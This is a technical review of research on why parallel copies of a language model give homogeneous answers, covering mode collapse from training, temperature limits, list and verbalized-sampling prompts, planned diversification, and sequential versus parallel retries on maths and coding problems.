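The first row compares repeated answers from one model with answers from several people, because a person asked the same question 50 times would remember the earlier attempts. That is a fair comparison for someone choosing between ten copies and ten people, but it mixes the variety within one writer with the variety between writers. Comparing two different models with two different people avoids this problem, and the models' answers were still more alike in all 13 languages except Basque, where the people's answers were more alike.

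The result did not depend on the embedding model. Davey and colleagues also measured the overlap between answers' sets of four-character fragments, which was 0.275 for answers from the same model and 0.133 for answers from different people. The models wrote about four times as much as the people, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap. This correction is crude because it compares the openings of long model answers with mostly complete human answers.

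Three human answers are too few to show the range of human ideas on a single prompt, but averaging over 390 prompts makes the overall gap fairly reliable. The measures are also sensitive to style, so part of the gap may come from models writing alike. Counting categories of ideas partly avoids this problem. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 990 ideas from people with 990 from a model. The people's ideas covered 28 categories and 209 combinations of categories, while the model's covered 22 categories but only 89 combinations.

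The human baseline thus supports a weaker form of the hivemind claim. On these prompts, models' answers are more alike than people's, and answers from copies of one model are more alike than answers from different models. Adding copies may not close the gap in variety between models and people. According to the survey *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), each additional essay by a model adds less new material than the one before, and the decline is faster than for people's essays.

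### Models that cannot follow a distribution

When a request has many good answers, a varied model would spread its probability over them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested this in a setting where the right spread is known. They asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100 in 200 separate calls at temperature 1.0. It answered 42 in 78 per cent of the calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 per cent.

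Jang and colleagues also asked the model for A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with 30 per cent. All 200 calls returned A. Swapping the percentages made the model switch to B, so the instruction did affect the output, but the separate calls never reproduced the 70/30 split, even though each context contained the percentages. When asked to describe the distribution in a single call, the model correctly gave 70 and 30.

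The problem also arises with opinions. In a common research method, a model answers survey questions as if it were a person of a given age, education and so on. Jang and colleagues ran 100 combinations of persona and question 50 times each. In 57 per cent of the combinations, all 50 answers were the same, so a researcher who treated them as 50 respondents would have learned nothing from the last 49.

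### How training narrows the answers

Developers first train a base model to predict text from a very large collection. They then train it to be a useful assistant, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from judgments of which answers are better, often by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers with one marked as preferred. Some developers add reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result.

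Preference training can narrow the answers even if every judgment is sensible. Its usual aim is to raise the reward without moving the model too far from where it started. Let π₀(y) be the probability of answer y before this stage, r(y) its reward, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away. The ideal result is

- π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Now suppose that judges slightly prefer familiar answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from Zhang et al. that they do: given equally correct answers, people tend to favour the one that a base model considers more likely. If this adds α ln π₀(y) to the reward, and the answers are otherwise equally good, the result becomes

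- π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β)

If three metaphors start with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent and α/β is 3, raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 87, 11 and 2 per cent. A mild preference for the familiar has made the leading answer dominant, and collecting more judgments of the same kind would not correct this.

Errors in the reward can have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and compared them with scores from reward models, which replace human judges during training. The scores matched the ratings less well among answers that people rated about equally. If a reward model scores one of several equally good answers higher, training will favour that answer even though it is no better than the others.

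Three studies measured how the spread of answers changed after each training stage. Liu tested Zephyr, a model built on Mistral-7B, and counted the questions on which all the sampled answers fell into one group. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2 and measured how far its answers were from a requested distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. Karouzos and colleagues tested two versions of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks and measured the variety of meaning in their answers as a percentage of the base model's. Higher numbers mean less variety in the first two rows and more in the last two.

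| Model and measure | Base | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, questions with one group of answers | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | not used |
| OLMo-2, distance from the requested distribution | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |
| Olmo 3 Think, variety retained | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, variety retained | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Both fine-tuning and preference optimisation appear to contribute to the collapse, although Liu attributed it to preference optimisation. Preference optimisation contributed more in Zephyr, but OLMo-2 lost about as much variety at fine-tuning as at DPO, and Olmo 3 Think lost nearly everything at fine-tuning. The severity also depends on the training recipe. Liu found that Tulu-3's answers fell into a single group on only 0.5 per cent of questions, although it had also gone through DPO, compared with 28.5 per cent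 for the assistant version of Qwen3-14B.

The training data better explain where Olmo 3 lost its variety. The fine-tuning examples for the Think version came from just two other models, while those for Instruct came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered some variety from there. Training data also appear to explain a more specific case. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's habit of writing about a character named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

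The Think model's loss of variety in meaning came from its weights, which every copy has, not from reasoning before answering. When Karouzos and colleagues made the model skip its reasoning, accuracy fell by up to 32 percentage points, but the variety did not return on most tasks.

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, less than a tenth of the drop in variety remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following instructions. For stories, a language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' work to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time, while the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

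Not every model loses variety at every stage of training. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) found that the number of usefully different answers held steady or rose when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was given further preference training. That model had already been trained as an assistant, so most of the loss of variety may have happened earlier. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found some models whose answers were more varied than the human texts they were meant to match.

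### Why raising the temperature helps little

Raising the temperature can do little to vary the answers when one dominates. For some of the requested distributions, Jang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's top token scored at least 14 higher than the next. At temperature T, a gap of 14 gives odds of exp(14/T) to 1, which is still about 1,100 to 1 at the maximum setting of 2. A 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17.

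The temperature also affects every token, while only a few tokens determine the idea. Suppose one token decides between two metaphors, with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and each of the other 200 tokens has a sensible option at 99.9 per cent and a nonsensical one at 0.1 per cent. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of the rarer metaphor from 10 to 25 per cent. It also lowers the probability of each sensible option to 96.9 per cent, so the chance of a text with no nonsensical token falls from 82 to 0.2 per cent.

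Flattening the probabilities of whole answers would undo the sharpening in the formula above more directly. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from the usual temperature, which is applied token by token, and notes that flattening whole answers tends to keep the text coherent. But sampling this way exactly is computationally intractable, because it would require comparing the probabilities of all possible texts.

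Raising the temperature produced only small measured gains in variety. In Liu's test, the share of questions whose answers all belonged to one group fell from 62 per cent at a temperature of 0.3 to 40 per cent at 1.0, then only to 38 per cent at 1.5. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of categories from 22 to 23 and the number of combinations from 89 to 97, far below the 209 combinations that people produced. At 2.0, the output was often too garbled to classify.

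Jiang and colleagues got usable text at a temperature of 2.0 by adding min-p, a rule that discards any token much less likely than the top one. Even with min-p, 61.2 per cent of pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues object that min-p has not been shown to increase variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other remedies. They found that rewording the prompt to ask for originality did increase the spread of the embeddings.

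Other results suggest that changing the context varies answers more than adding randomness does. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), higher temperatures added some variety, but having a model think in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 gave about as much as thinking in English at 2.0. Between calls, Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona. This raised the entropy of the answers by 0.417, compared with 0.069 from a temperature of 1.5 and 0.003 from changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words.

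Copies that run in separate contexts with the same prompt tend to give similar answers, because they all sample from the same distribution, which training has often made narrow. Running more copies makes an unusual answer more likely to appear, but most answers will still repeat the most common one. To get ten substantially different ideas from ten copies, the user generally has to put something different in each context.

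## Asking one context for many different ideas

One way to vary the contexts is to show the model the answers it has already given. Kang and Zhang (2025) measured how much this helps in *The Road Less Traveled*. They told DeepSeek-V3.1 that an alien spaceship had dropped 20 treasures in different districts of China, and asked where the treasures might have landed. They collected 500 locations in each of three ways, all at temperature 1.

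| Locations per call | Calls | Different locations among the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 11 |
| 5 | 100 | 22 |
| 10 | 50 | 80 |

The calls that asked for one location soon stopped producing new ones, while the calls that asked for ten were still adding new locations at the end. No call saw another call's list, so the whole gain came from within individual calls. Even so, 420 of the 500 locations in the lists of ten were repeats.

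This result came from one model and one prompt, but a broader test found a similar pattern. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, used 18 open-weight models to collect 50 answers to each of a set of open-ended requests. With a model picked at random for each request, asking for one answer per call gave an average of 13.7 different answers, asking for two gave 18.3, and asking for every answer the model could think of gave 27.8.

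### How a list uses up the likeliest answer

Suppose a model, when asked for a metaphor for time, chooses a river in 80 per cent of its answers, a thief in 10 per cent, a weaver in 6 per cent and a sculptor in 4 per cent. Four separate copies would produce 1.7 different metaphors on average. Getting the sculptor once would take 25 copies on average.

If one instance is asked for four different metaphors, it will probably begin with the river. The river is then in its context, and a model that follows instructions will almost never repeat it. The other three metaphors share the remaining probability, so the thief now has a 50 per cent chance, the weaver 30 and the sculptor 20. Each new item rules out another likely metaphor, so the fourth is one that a fresh copy would hardly ever offer.

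This also explains why lists from separate calls repeat each other. Every list starts from the same distribution and tends to go through the same common answers in a similar order. For example, when GPT-4o was told not to pick 42, it mostly picked 37. Unusual answers come mainly later in a list, which may be why doubling the length of Kang and Zhang's lists nearly quadrupled the number of different locations.

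Seeing earlier answers does not guarantee variety, however. Let pᵢ be the probability of idea i in a fresh context, and suppose that using an idea multiplies its weight by λ:

- P(next idea is i) ∝ λpᵢ if i has already appeared, and pᵢ if it has not

At λ = 0 the instance never repeats itself, as in the list above. At λ = 1 the history has no effect, and the instance behaves like a series of parallel copies, with an 80 per cent chance of choosing the river again. At λ = 3 that chance rises to 92 per cent, and the single context is less varied than the copies. Whether a single context is more varied than parallel copies therefore depends on whether the instance avoids its earlier output or builds on it. The wording of the request strongly influences this, as do the length and kind of the answers.

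### Verbalized sampling

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) proposed asking one instance for a list of answers and the probability of each. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking five copies for one joke each.

*Verbalized Sampling* starts from typicality bias, its name for the raters' preference for familiar text described earlier. The paper measures this bias on HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings of models' answers, using 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers to the same prompt. The weight of the bias, α in the earlier formula, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. A weight of zero would mean no bias.

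A model trained on such ratings tends to give the most typical reply to a request. If a user asks for one joke, that reply is the most typical joke, but if the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities, it is a typical set of five, which contains several different jokes. The training still narrows the model's choice of reply, but there is some variety within a reply that lists several jokes.

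Training stages other than preference training also contribute to the narrowing, but the prompt could still work in those cases because it only requires the favoured reply to contain several different answers.

To test it, Zhang and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of 100 prompts for poems, stories and jokes. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. List requests produced five answers per call. The scores below are 100 × (1 − average cosine similarity), so higher scores mean more variety.

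| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer in each fresh context | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| One conversation, asking for another each turn | 14.9 | 26.0 | 57.6 |
| List of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| List of five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as separate answers. Asking for a plain list accounts for about nine-tenths of that gain for jokes, two-thirds for poems and three-fifths for stories. Human raters scored the difference between pairs of outputs from 1 to 4. Their scores for jokes followed a similar pattern, with 1.83 for separate answers, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For stories, the plain list barely changed the score, from 2.74 to 2.76, but adding probabilities raised it to 3.06.

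Verbalized sampling also recovered some of the variety that training appeared to have removed. The developers of Tulu-3 released versions of the model from each stage of training. The score for separate answers fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the DPO version scored about 15.

It is less clear what the probabilities contribute. The model writes them as part of its text, and nothing ties them to the token probabilities it samples from. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports trials that replaced "probability" with "percentage", "confidence" or "perplexity", a technical measure that is lower for likelier text. No wording had a significant overall advantage, which suggests that the exact meaning of the number matters little. But when the prompt asked for answers with probabilities below a threshold, lowering the threshold generally increased variety, so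 the numbers do give the user some control.

Stated probabilities matter more when the aim is to reproduce a distribution. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 4 in 297 of 600 separate calls asking for the roll of a die. Plain lists came much closer to equal frequencies, and lists with probabilities came closer still. But a complete plain list of the American states contains each state exactly once, so it can't show that some are more common answers than others. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's answers with the distribution of states in a large collection of web pages, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. The plain list scored 0.438 and the stated probabilities 0.139. Jang and colleagues found the same contrast between one reply and separate calls with their 70/30 split.

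Liu and colleagues later found no benefit from asking for probabilities when the aim was a wide range of good answers. They scored each set of answers by adding up the quality of the different ones and dividing by the highest possible total. For 50 answers, GPT-4o scored 11.0 per cent when asked simply to list everything and 8.7 per cent when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B scored 10.0 and 9.2 per cent. Their prompts asked for as many answers as possible, not five at a time, so this is not a strict replication. Both studies found that a list did better than separate answers, but only the earlier one found a further gain from probabilities.

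### How long a list can grow

Models often end a list long before they run out of possible answers. When Liu and colleagues asked for every answer a model could think of, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an average of 7.2 per reply and GPT-5.4 gave 7.4. Qwen3-14B had the highest average, 14.0. Reaching 50 answers therefore took several fresh contexts, each of which could start again with the model's most likely answers.

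Quality also falls as a list grows. In tests by Liu and colleagues, answers averaged 4.9 on a ten-point scale when each call asked for one, 4.5 when it asked for two and 3.7 when it asked for all of them. Later items were worse and more uneven than earlier ones. On a second set of requests, listed answers were only about a third as long as single ones, so some of the drop may reflect brevity rather than weaker ideas. The scores also came from a reward model, not from people. Still, the combined score for quality and variety rose from 9.9 to 18.1 per cent, because there were about twice as many different answers. A list therefore helps a user who wants many answers to choose from, but asking for one answer is better when only one good answer is needed.

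*Verbalized Sampling* reports the same trade-off for poems. As the number of poems requested per call rose from 1 to 20, variety increased and quality fell, whether or not the model also had to state probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used five per call for most of their tests.

Long answers cause different problems. Kang and Zhang considered listing full solutions to mathematics and programming problems, but noted that the text could outgrow the context. They also warned that as the history lengthens, later solutions tend to reuse intermediate steps from earlier ones, so they are no longer complete or separate attempts. Short answers such as locations carry less of this risk because they contain little to reuse.

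The length at which a context stops producing new ideas depends on how many good answers exist, how long each one is and how much quality the user will give up for variety.

### When early ideas shape later ones

An instance can avoid repeating an idea and still build on it. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* gives the example of a smart kettlebell and a smart skipping rope, which are different products but both have sensors, tracking and a companion app. The researchers call this narrowing of ideas "fixation", a term from the psychology of creativity.

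GPT-4o suggested ten fitness products in each of 99 conversations, one at a time and with its earlier suggestions visible. The prompt did not ask for the ideas to differ. Each idea received three labels, for its area of fitness, the need it met and its form, so it could add at most three new categories. Each idea after the first added about 1.02 on average. People doing the same task added new categories at almost exactly the same rate.

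At that rate, ten ideas from one conversation cover roughly 12 categories. The first ideas from ten separate conversations covered only 8.7 on average, so even a conversation with fixation was more varied than a set of fresh copies. Among people, however, the first ideas of ten individuals covered 14.3 categories, more than the 12 or so that one person reached with ten ideas. This is because copies of a model with the same prompt start in much the same place, unlike different people. Variety was even lower in the newer gpt-5.6-sol, where ten first ideas covered 4.2 categories on average, compared with the three that ten identical ideas would have covered.

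Changing the procedure reduced fixation. The researchers had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more distinct, and only then expand them into full ideas. The number of new categories per idea rose from 1.02 to 1.35. This version also produced all ten ideas in one reply, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking for more distinct ideas. Short titles probably helped too, because they left less detail in the context for the model to copy into later ideas. People who followed a similar procedure did not improve.

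### Giving each copy its own direction

Most of these comparisons put parallel copies at a disadvantage because every copy gets the same plain prompt. Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026), in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*, tested whether better prompts could make the copies' answers more varied without showing them any earlier answers. They used GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 12 tasks: four very short stories, five requests for a new use for an everyday object such as a shoe or a key, and three slogans. They collected 150 outputs for each combination of model, task and method, and measured the average semantic distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between pairs.

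The simplest change was to add one sentence asking each copy to stand out from other responses that the same task might produce. The model has not seen those responses but may be able to predict them. The added sentence raised the average distance by 0.04 for GPT-5.4, 0.05 for Gemini and 0.06 for Claude, and used about 10% more tokens than the plain prompt. Automatic quality scores also rose, by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations.

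The second change added a planning step, in which one call proposed five broad directions for the task. Thirty copies then worked on each direction without seeing each other's output. With the instruction to stand out also added, the average distance rose by 0.17 for GPT-5.4, 0.25 for Claude and 0.13 for Gemini. Ibrahim and colleagues also sorted the outputs for each task into groups by meaning and measured how evenly they spread across the groups. On average, 7.4 outputs from the planned pools matched the spread of all 150 from the plain prompt, compared with 17.9 outputs when the instruction was used without a plan.

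They compared these methods with one in which the model wrote 150 answers and then 150 replacements. In the strongest version, the model was shown three of the first answers in each new call and had to produce something different. For GPT-5.4, this increased the average distance by 0.17, the same increase as the plan gave. But it used 3.71 times as many tokens as the plain prompt, counting intermediate tokens, while the plan used 1.61 times as many. For Claude and Gemini, the plan gave slightly more variety and used fewer tokens.

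Showing copies real answers did have the advantage of preventing near-duplicates better, presumably because 30 copies with the same direction can still arrive at the same idea. But it mattered which answers each copy saw. When every call had to avoid the same three representative answers, the outputs spread less widely across the groups than with the plan. If all copies avoid the same answers, they may all move to the same next-best one.

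The tests by Ibrahim and colleagues relied on embeddings and automatic measures of quality, so they do not establish that people would find the more varied pools more useful. They show that separate copies can be much more varied than they are with a plain prompt. They do not show that planned copies beat a good list from one context, because no test asked a single context to list many ideas.

Giving each copy a persona is another way to vary their ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* gave each conversation a randomly chosen character, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The first ideas from ten such conversations covered 14.1 categories, almost the same as for ten people. But the persona stayed in the context, and later ideas added only 0.88 new categories each, compared with 1.02 without a persona. Combining personas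 with the procedure of writing and revising titles gave the widest range, with 240 different combinations of labels across 83 conversations. The same number of people produced 196, and the model with neither change produced 85.

### Listing briefly, then working separately

A planning call writes a short list of directions in one context, where each direction can differ from those before it. Kang and Zhang use the same division of work for longer problems. One instance lists brief sketches of different methods, and separate calls turn each sketch into a full solution. Each call receives only the problem and its own sketch, so it cannot reuse working from another solution. The sketches take up little of the first instance's context, and the longer work of writing the solutions can run in parallel.

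They developed this procedure for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the successful ones more likely. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on groups of 16 attempts at a version of the treasure task with 20 correct sites. When the model made each attempt separately, training reinforced the first correct site it found until every output named that site, which covered only 5 per cent of the correct sites. When the model listed all 16 attempts in one response, it kept finding new sites and reached 77 per cent. The way a developer samples attempts during training can therefore affect how varied the outputs of every later copy of the model are.

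A shared plan also brings back some of the dependence that separate contexts avoid. In Ibrahim and colleagues' design, one poor direction would affect 30 of the 150 outputs, and any promising direction that the planning call missed would be absent from the instructions for all 150. Checking the five short directions before the copies start is much easier than noticing a missing direction afterwards.

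## Retrying a hard problem in one context or in several

When a problem has only one right answer, variety is useful only if it leads some attempt to that answer. A user with time for eight attempts can give the problem to eight fresh copies, or ask one instance to answer it eight times in a row. Researchers score the results by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, and by final accuracy, the share for which the submitted answer is right. The submitted answer is usually chosen by vote if the attempts are separate, or is the last one if they are successive.

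### Eight separate answers or eight in a row

Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two arrangements on models from the Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families. DeepSeek-R1-Distill is a set of smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. They finished the work before September 2025, so all of these models are now more than a year old.

Their mathematics test was AIME 2025, which has 30 problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. For separate attempts, they drew groups of solutions from a pool of 64 and took a majority vote in each group. For successive attempts, they ran chains of eight solutions eight times and scored the latest answer. Some chains were auto-regressive, with the full history in the context, and others were Markov, with only the latest solution.

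For the same number of solutions, voting among separate attempts was more accurate than retrying in a chain, especially for the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models. Markov chains did slightly better than auto-regressive ones. The short prompt "Please re-answer" worked better than a longer one that told the model to find and fix problems in its previous response. With the longer prompt, the Qwen3 models sometimes became less accurate as the chain went on.

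The programming test was LiveCodeBench v5, a set of 167 problems. Each problem comes with a few public tests, but a program counts as correct only if it also passes a larger set of hidden tests. Gu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write extra tests similar to the public ones, and they submitted the program that passed the most tests from each group of separate attempts. In some chains, they gave the model the error messages from the public tests before it tried again. Separate attempts also did better than chains on this test. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved along a Markov chain, but it made no progress when it kept all its earlier solutions.

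### Three possible causes

Gu and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap. One was that separate attempts benefit from the vote or the tests that pick the final answer. To check this, they applied the same selection rules to the solutions within each chain. Voting within a chain did not make the mathematics answers more accurate. In programming, selection narrowed the gap because it recovered correct programs that later attempts had spoiled. But even with a perfect judge, which picks a correct solution whenever there is one, a gap remained, and it was sometimes larger. Accuracy under a perfect judge equals coverage, so the chains had found correct solutions to fewer problems before any selection.

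Another explanation was that long contexts make models less accurate. To test this, the researchers put unrelated code before each programming problem and still sampled separate attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2 per cent of the problems per attempt with no added code and 63.2 per cent with about 32,000 tokens of it. When a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts was correct, the figure was 77.8 per cent in both cases. Markov chains also did worse than separate attempts, even though their inputs were not much longer. Length alone therefore does not explain the gap, although a model may be able to ignore unrelated code more easily than its own wrong solution.

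The best-supported explanation was that chains explore less than separate attempts. Gu and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between embeddings of solutions to the same problem. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on programming, it averaged 0.877 between separate attempts, 0.963 within Markov chains and 0.966 within auto-regressive chains. A second embedding model also showed higher similarity within chains, but the gap was smaller, from 0.973 to 0.990. The models also produced shorter thinking traces when earlier solutions were in context. In auto-regressive chains of up to eight solutions, the average trace fell below 2,000 tokens, although nothing limited its length.

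One example is Qwen3-14B's repeated answer of 147 to the ordered-triples problem, where the correct answer is 735. These are the last three digits of the counts. The model calculated 177,147 triples, but there are five times as many, 885,735. It assumed that the remainders are evenly spread, which a small check would have disproved. Cubes leave a remainder of only 0, 1 or 8 when divided by 9, so 7 of the 27 equally common combinations add up to a multiple of 9, while an even spread would give 3. The eighth attempt repeated the assumption without checking it.

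The researchers also searched Qwen3-14B for induction heads, components that detect an earlier occurrence of a pattern and help the model continue it in the same way. They found such heads linking each new solution to the earlier ones, whether those were right or wrong. This is consistent with the model copying its earlier solutions, but it doesn't establish how much of the repetition the heads caused.

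Earlier solutions can still be useful. When Gu and colleagues sampled separate continuations from a context that already held several solutions, a single continuation was more accurate on average than a fresh attempt. But the earlier solutions also made the continuations less varied, and choosing perfectly among many continuations was less accurate than choosing perfectly among many fresh attempts.

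Chains also did better with more informative feedback. When the feedback included errors on the hidden tests as well as the public ones, chains of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model caught up with separate attempts, but chains of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model still did worse. Users rarely have such complete tests, but the result suggests that a chain is more useful when an external check shows that an answer is wrong.

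### Chains that settle into an attractor

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) describes repeated revision as movement through a space of possible answers. It defines an attractor as a set of answers that the process rarely leaves, that some wider set of answers leads into with high probability, and that contains no smaller attractor. In the experiments, the chance of leaving at the next step had to be below 10 per cent. A set of correct answers can be an attractor, which is what a user would want. Attractors are harmful when the process settles on wrong answers before finding a right one.

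To find attractors, Rance and colleagues had a model summarise each answer, grouped the summaries by meaning and counted how often a chain moved from one group to another. They tested three revision methods: the model criticised and then rewrote its answer, answered afresh from a one-page summary of its earlier work, or worked from a mix of several earlier answers in each new context. They tried each method with three models on three sets of problems, two in mathematics and one in games, for a total of 27 combinations. On average, 53.8 per cent of chains entered an attractor within their first four states, with a range of 23.3 to 88.7 per cent. A state is one answer or, in the mixing method, one set of answers.

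One olympiad problem is to find the smallest n such that, in any convex polygon with 1,001 sides, the lengths of any n diagonals add up to at least the total length of the other diagonals. One chain started with the correct answer, 499,000, and kept returning to it. Another made elementary errors in its first three answers. From the fourth onwards, it repeated a long, false argument that a regular polygon must be the worst case.

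An attractor does not always keep the model from a right answer. Among pairs of chains that worked on the same question and both ended in attractors, 15.4 per cent had one attractor with only wrong answers and one with at least one correct answer. In those cases the model could clearly have done better than the chain that ended with only wrong answers. Rance and colleagues estimate that escaping such attractors would improve accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points. Many of the other chains had settled on a correct answer or were working on a problem that the model might never have solved.

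They then sent each call to a model chosen at random from GPT OSS 120B and two weaker models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. The share of chains that entered an attractor within four states fell from 53.0 per cent with GPT OSS 120B alone to 31.8 per cent with the mixture. Coverage was 3.3 points higher than for 60 separate attempts by the same mixture.

That baseline is a little weak, because 60 separate attempts by GPT OSS 120B alone covered more problems than 60 by the mixture. Averaged over the three problem sets, the reported coverage figures are:

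| Attempts | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Separate, mixture of models | 74.0% |
| Separate, GPT OSS 120B only | 75.4% |
| Successive, GPT OSS 120B only | 75.0% |
| Successive, mixture of models | 77.3% |

With one model and 60 attempts, separate and successive attempts scored about the same. Chains of successive attempts that switched models scored roughly two points higher than the stronger baseline.

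In one case, a weak model's wrong answer helped another model find the correct one. GPT OSS 120B kept answering 17,424 to a number theory problem because its otherwise sound argument failed to exclude some even numbers. Gemma 3 12B often answered 132, which was further from the correct answer. When GPT OSS 120B had to reconcile the two answers, it identified the inconsistency, changed its answer to 263 and then reached the correct answer, 69,169. No model had solved the problem alone, either in separate attempts or in a chain.

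A mixture of models also switches away from correct answers more often. GPT OSS 120B alone had the highest final accuracy until Rance and colleagues tried a schedule that used the mixture more at the start and only the strongest model at the end. This schedule beat the single model by 2.2 points on the larger set of olympiad problems. Rephrasing the problem or raising the temperature did not clearly help.

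Attractors were also less common on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. Chains of GPT OSS 120B did better on these puzzles without switching. Rance and colleagues suggest that a mathematics problem gives a model a clear goal that it can wrongly conclude it has met, whereas these puzzles give it less basis for arguing that it has succeeded.

### When a fresh start is worth more than a retry

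A simple calculation shows when each arrangement should win. Let p be the probability that a fresh attempt is right. Let e be the probability that an instance which has so far been wrong gets the next attempt right. If both stay constant, coverage after N attempts is:

- Separate attempts: 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ
- Successive attempts: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − e)ᴺ⁻¹

The chain has higher coverage only if e is greater than p. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds 20 per cent of the time (p), but an instance that has started down a wrong path recovers on only 5 per cent of retries (e). Eight separate attempts then solve the problem 83 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a chain of eight. Suppose instead that a fresh attempt succeeds once in 1,000 times, but a failed attempt leaves useful partial work, so e is still 5 per cent. Eight separate attempts then solve the problem less than 1 per cent of the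 time, compared with 30 per cent for the chain.

When an instance keeps returning to wrong answers, e is very small, so starting again is the better choice. Continuing in the same context is better when each step depends on the one before it and a fresh copy would have to repeat all the earlier steps.

### Problems that need one long chain

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied such problems using graphs (networks of points and links). The model receives a shuffled list of links and must say which of two end points is connected to a given starting point. In the simplest version, the graph is two separate paths of L links each. If the model can look up the neighbours of only one point at a time, it can solve the problem in L − 1 look-ups by following the path from the start. Mirtaheri and colleagues prove that with no more than (L − 2)/2 look-ups, it does no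 better than a coin toss. The look-ups cannot be divided among copies, because each one reveals which point to look up next.

In a harder version, the start and end are separated by a series of junctions, each with a short route, a long route and a dead end. Nothing visible at the junction distinguishes them. The researchers trained one small model on only the shortest paths and another on full searches that back up when a route fails. On graphs of depth five, the searching model solved every problem, while the shortest-path model almost never found a valid path.

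At depth d, a chain that guesses at each junction takes the shortest route with probability 1/(3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹). At depth five that is 1 in 768, so about 530 short chains give an even chance that at least one succeeds. Each further level of depth multiplies the number of short chains needed by four but lengthens one long search by only a limited amount, so one long chain can do as well as exponentially many short ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues saw a similar pattern in larger models, including Qwen3-32B. These models needed about 1,000 tokens of reasoning before they did better than guessing.

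The proofs rest on simplified models of what a language model can do in a limited number of tokens, and the problems are artificial. The comparison also differs from Gu and colleagues'. Mirtaheri and colleagues varied how far one chain of reasoning could go, while Gu and colleagues let each attempt reason at length and then asked for another. Both results can therefore be true. Each attempt needs enough room to finish the steps that depend on one another, and beyond that point more attempts may help more than a longer one. Mirtaheri and colleagues also found that once their chains were long enough, adding chains became the more efficient way to improve.

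### What "matched compute" means

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, make the strongest claim for successive attempts on ordinary benchmarks. They gave five open-weight models three, six or nine steps on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions. Successive attempts did better than separate ones in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025 with six steps, where successive attempts scored 76.7 per cent and separate ones 30.0 per cent. Across all models and numbers of steps, the lead averaged about 19 points on the AIME sets and 4.5 on GPQA-Diamond.

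Both arrangements had the same total token allowance, but each separate attempt had to stop after 4,096 tokens. In a chain, the model could see its earlier reasoning, and the next prompt began "Wait, continue your analysis," so a chain of six could develop one line of reasoning for up to 24,576 tokens.

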